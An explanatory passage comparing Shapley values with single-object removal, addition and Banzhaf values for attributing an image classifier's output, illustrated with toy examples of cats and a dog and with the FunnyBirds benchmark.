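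| Summary | Either cat is enough | Both cats are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one from the full picture | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Add one to the empty picture | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The halves follow from two conditions that the Shapley value satisfies. The shares add up to the difference between the output for the full picture and the output for the empty one, and objects with the same effect in every combination get equal shares. The Shapley value also gives nothing to an object that never affects the output, and if a score is the sum of two other scores, an object's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

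Covert and colleagues point out that removing one object and adding one object satisfy all of these conditions except the one about the total. So the Shapley value is preferable to these simpler summaries only if the explanation should divide up the whole output. That is reasonable for an attribution map, whose values a reader may take as shares. But someone who wants to know whether the answer would stay the same without the left cat needs the 0 from single removal, and the Shapley value of one half would mislead them.

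Equal halves also hide whether the model needs one cat or two. A tester can recover this by calculating

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

the same arithmetic that Ky and colleagues use for pictures and text. The result is −1 when either cat is enough and +1 when the model needs both. A heatmap has no place for this number, because it belongs to the pair and not to any pixel.

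The Shapley value requires many more pictures than removing one object at a time. A scene with ten objects has 1,024 combinations, while single removal needs only the original and ten altered versions. The network must also be trained on nearly empty scenes. FunnyBirds meets this requirement because its training pictures leave out anywhere from zero to five parts. For each bird, 32 renderings would be enough to compute exact Shapley values.

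The shares also depend on what the tester counts as one object. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a picture contains a dog and at least one cat, and the picture shows a dog and two cats. If the tester counts three objects, the dog receives 2/3 and each cat 1/6, so the cats receive 1/3 in total. If the tester counts the two cats as one object, the dog receives 1/2 and the cats together receive 1/2. The Banzhaf value, a related summary that gives every combination of the other objects equal weight, assigns the cats 1/2 in total either way. But with three separate objects it assigns the dog 3/4, so the total is 1.25, which exceeds the model's output of 1.

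When a picture contains several objects, the tester must still decide how to divide the credit among them even if removal is perfect, and that decision can determine which attribution method passes. A method that hides each object once would match the single-removal reference exactly, and a method that computes exact Shapley values would match the Shapley reference. For the two cats, the first method gives scores of 0 and 0 and the second gives ½ and ½, although both describe the same model correctly.
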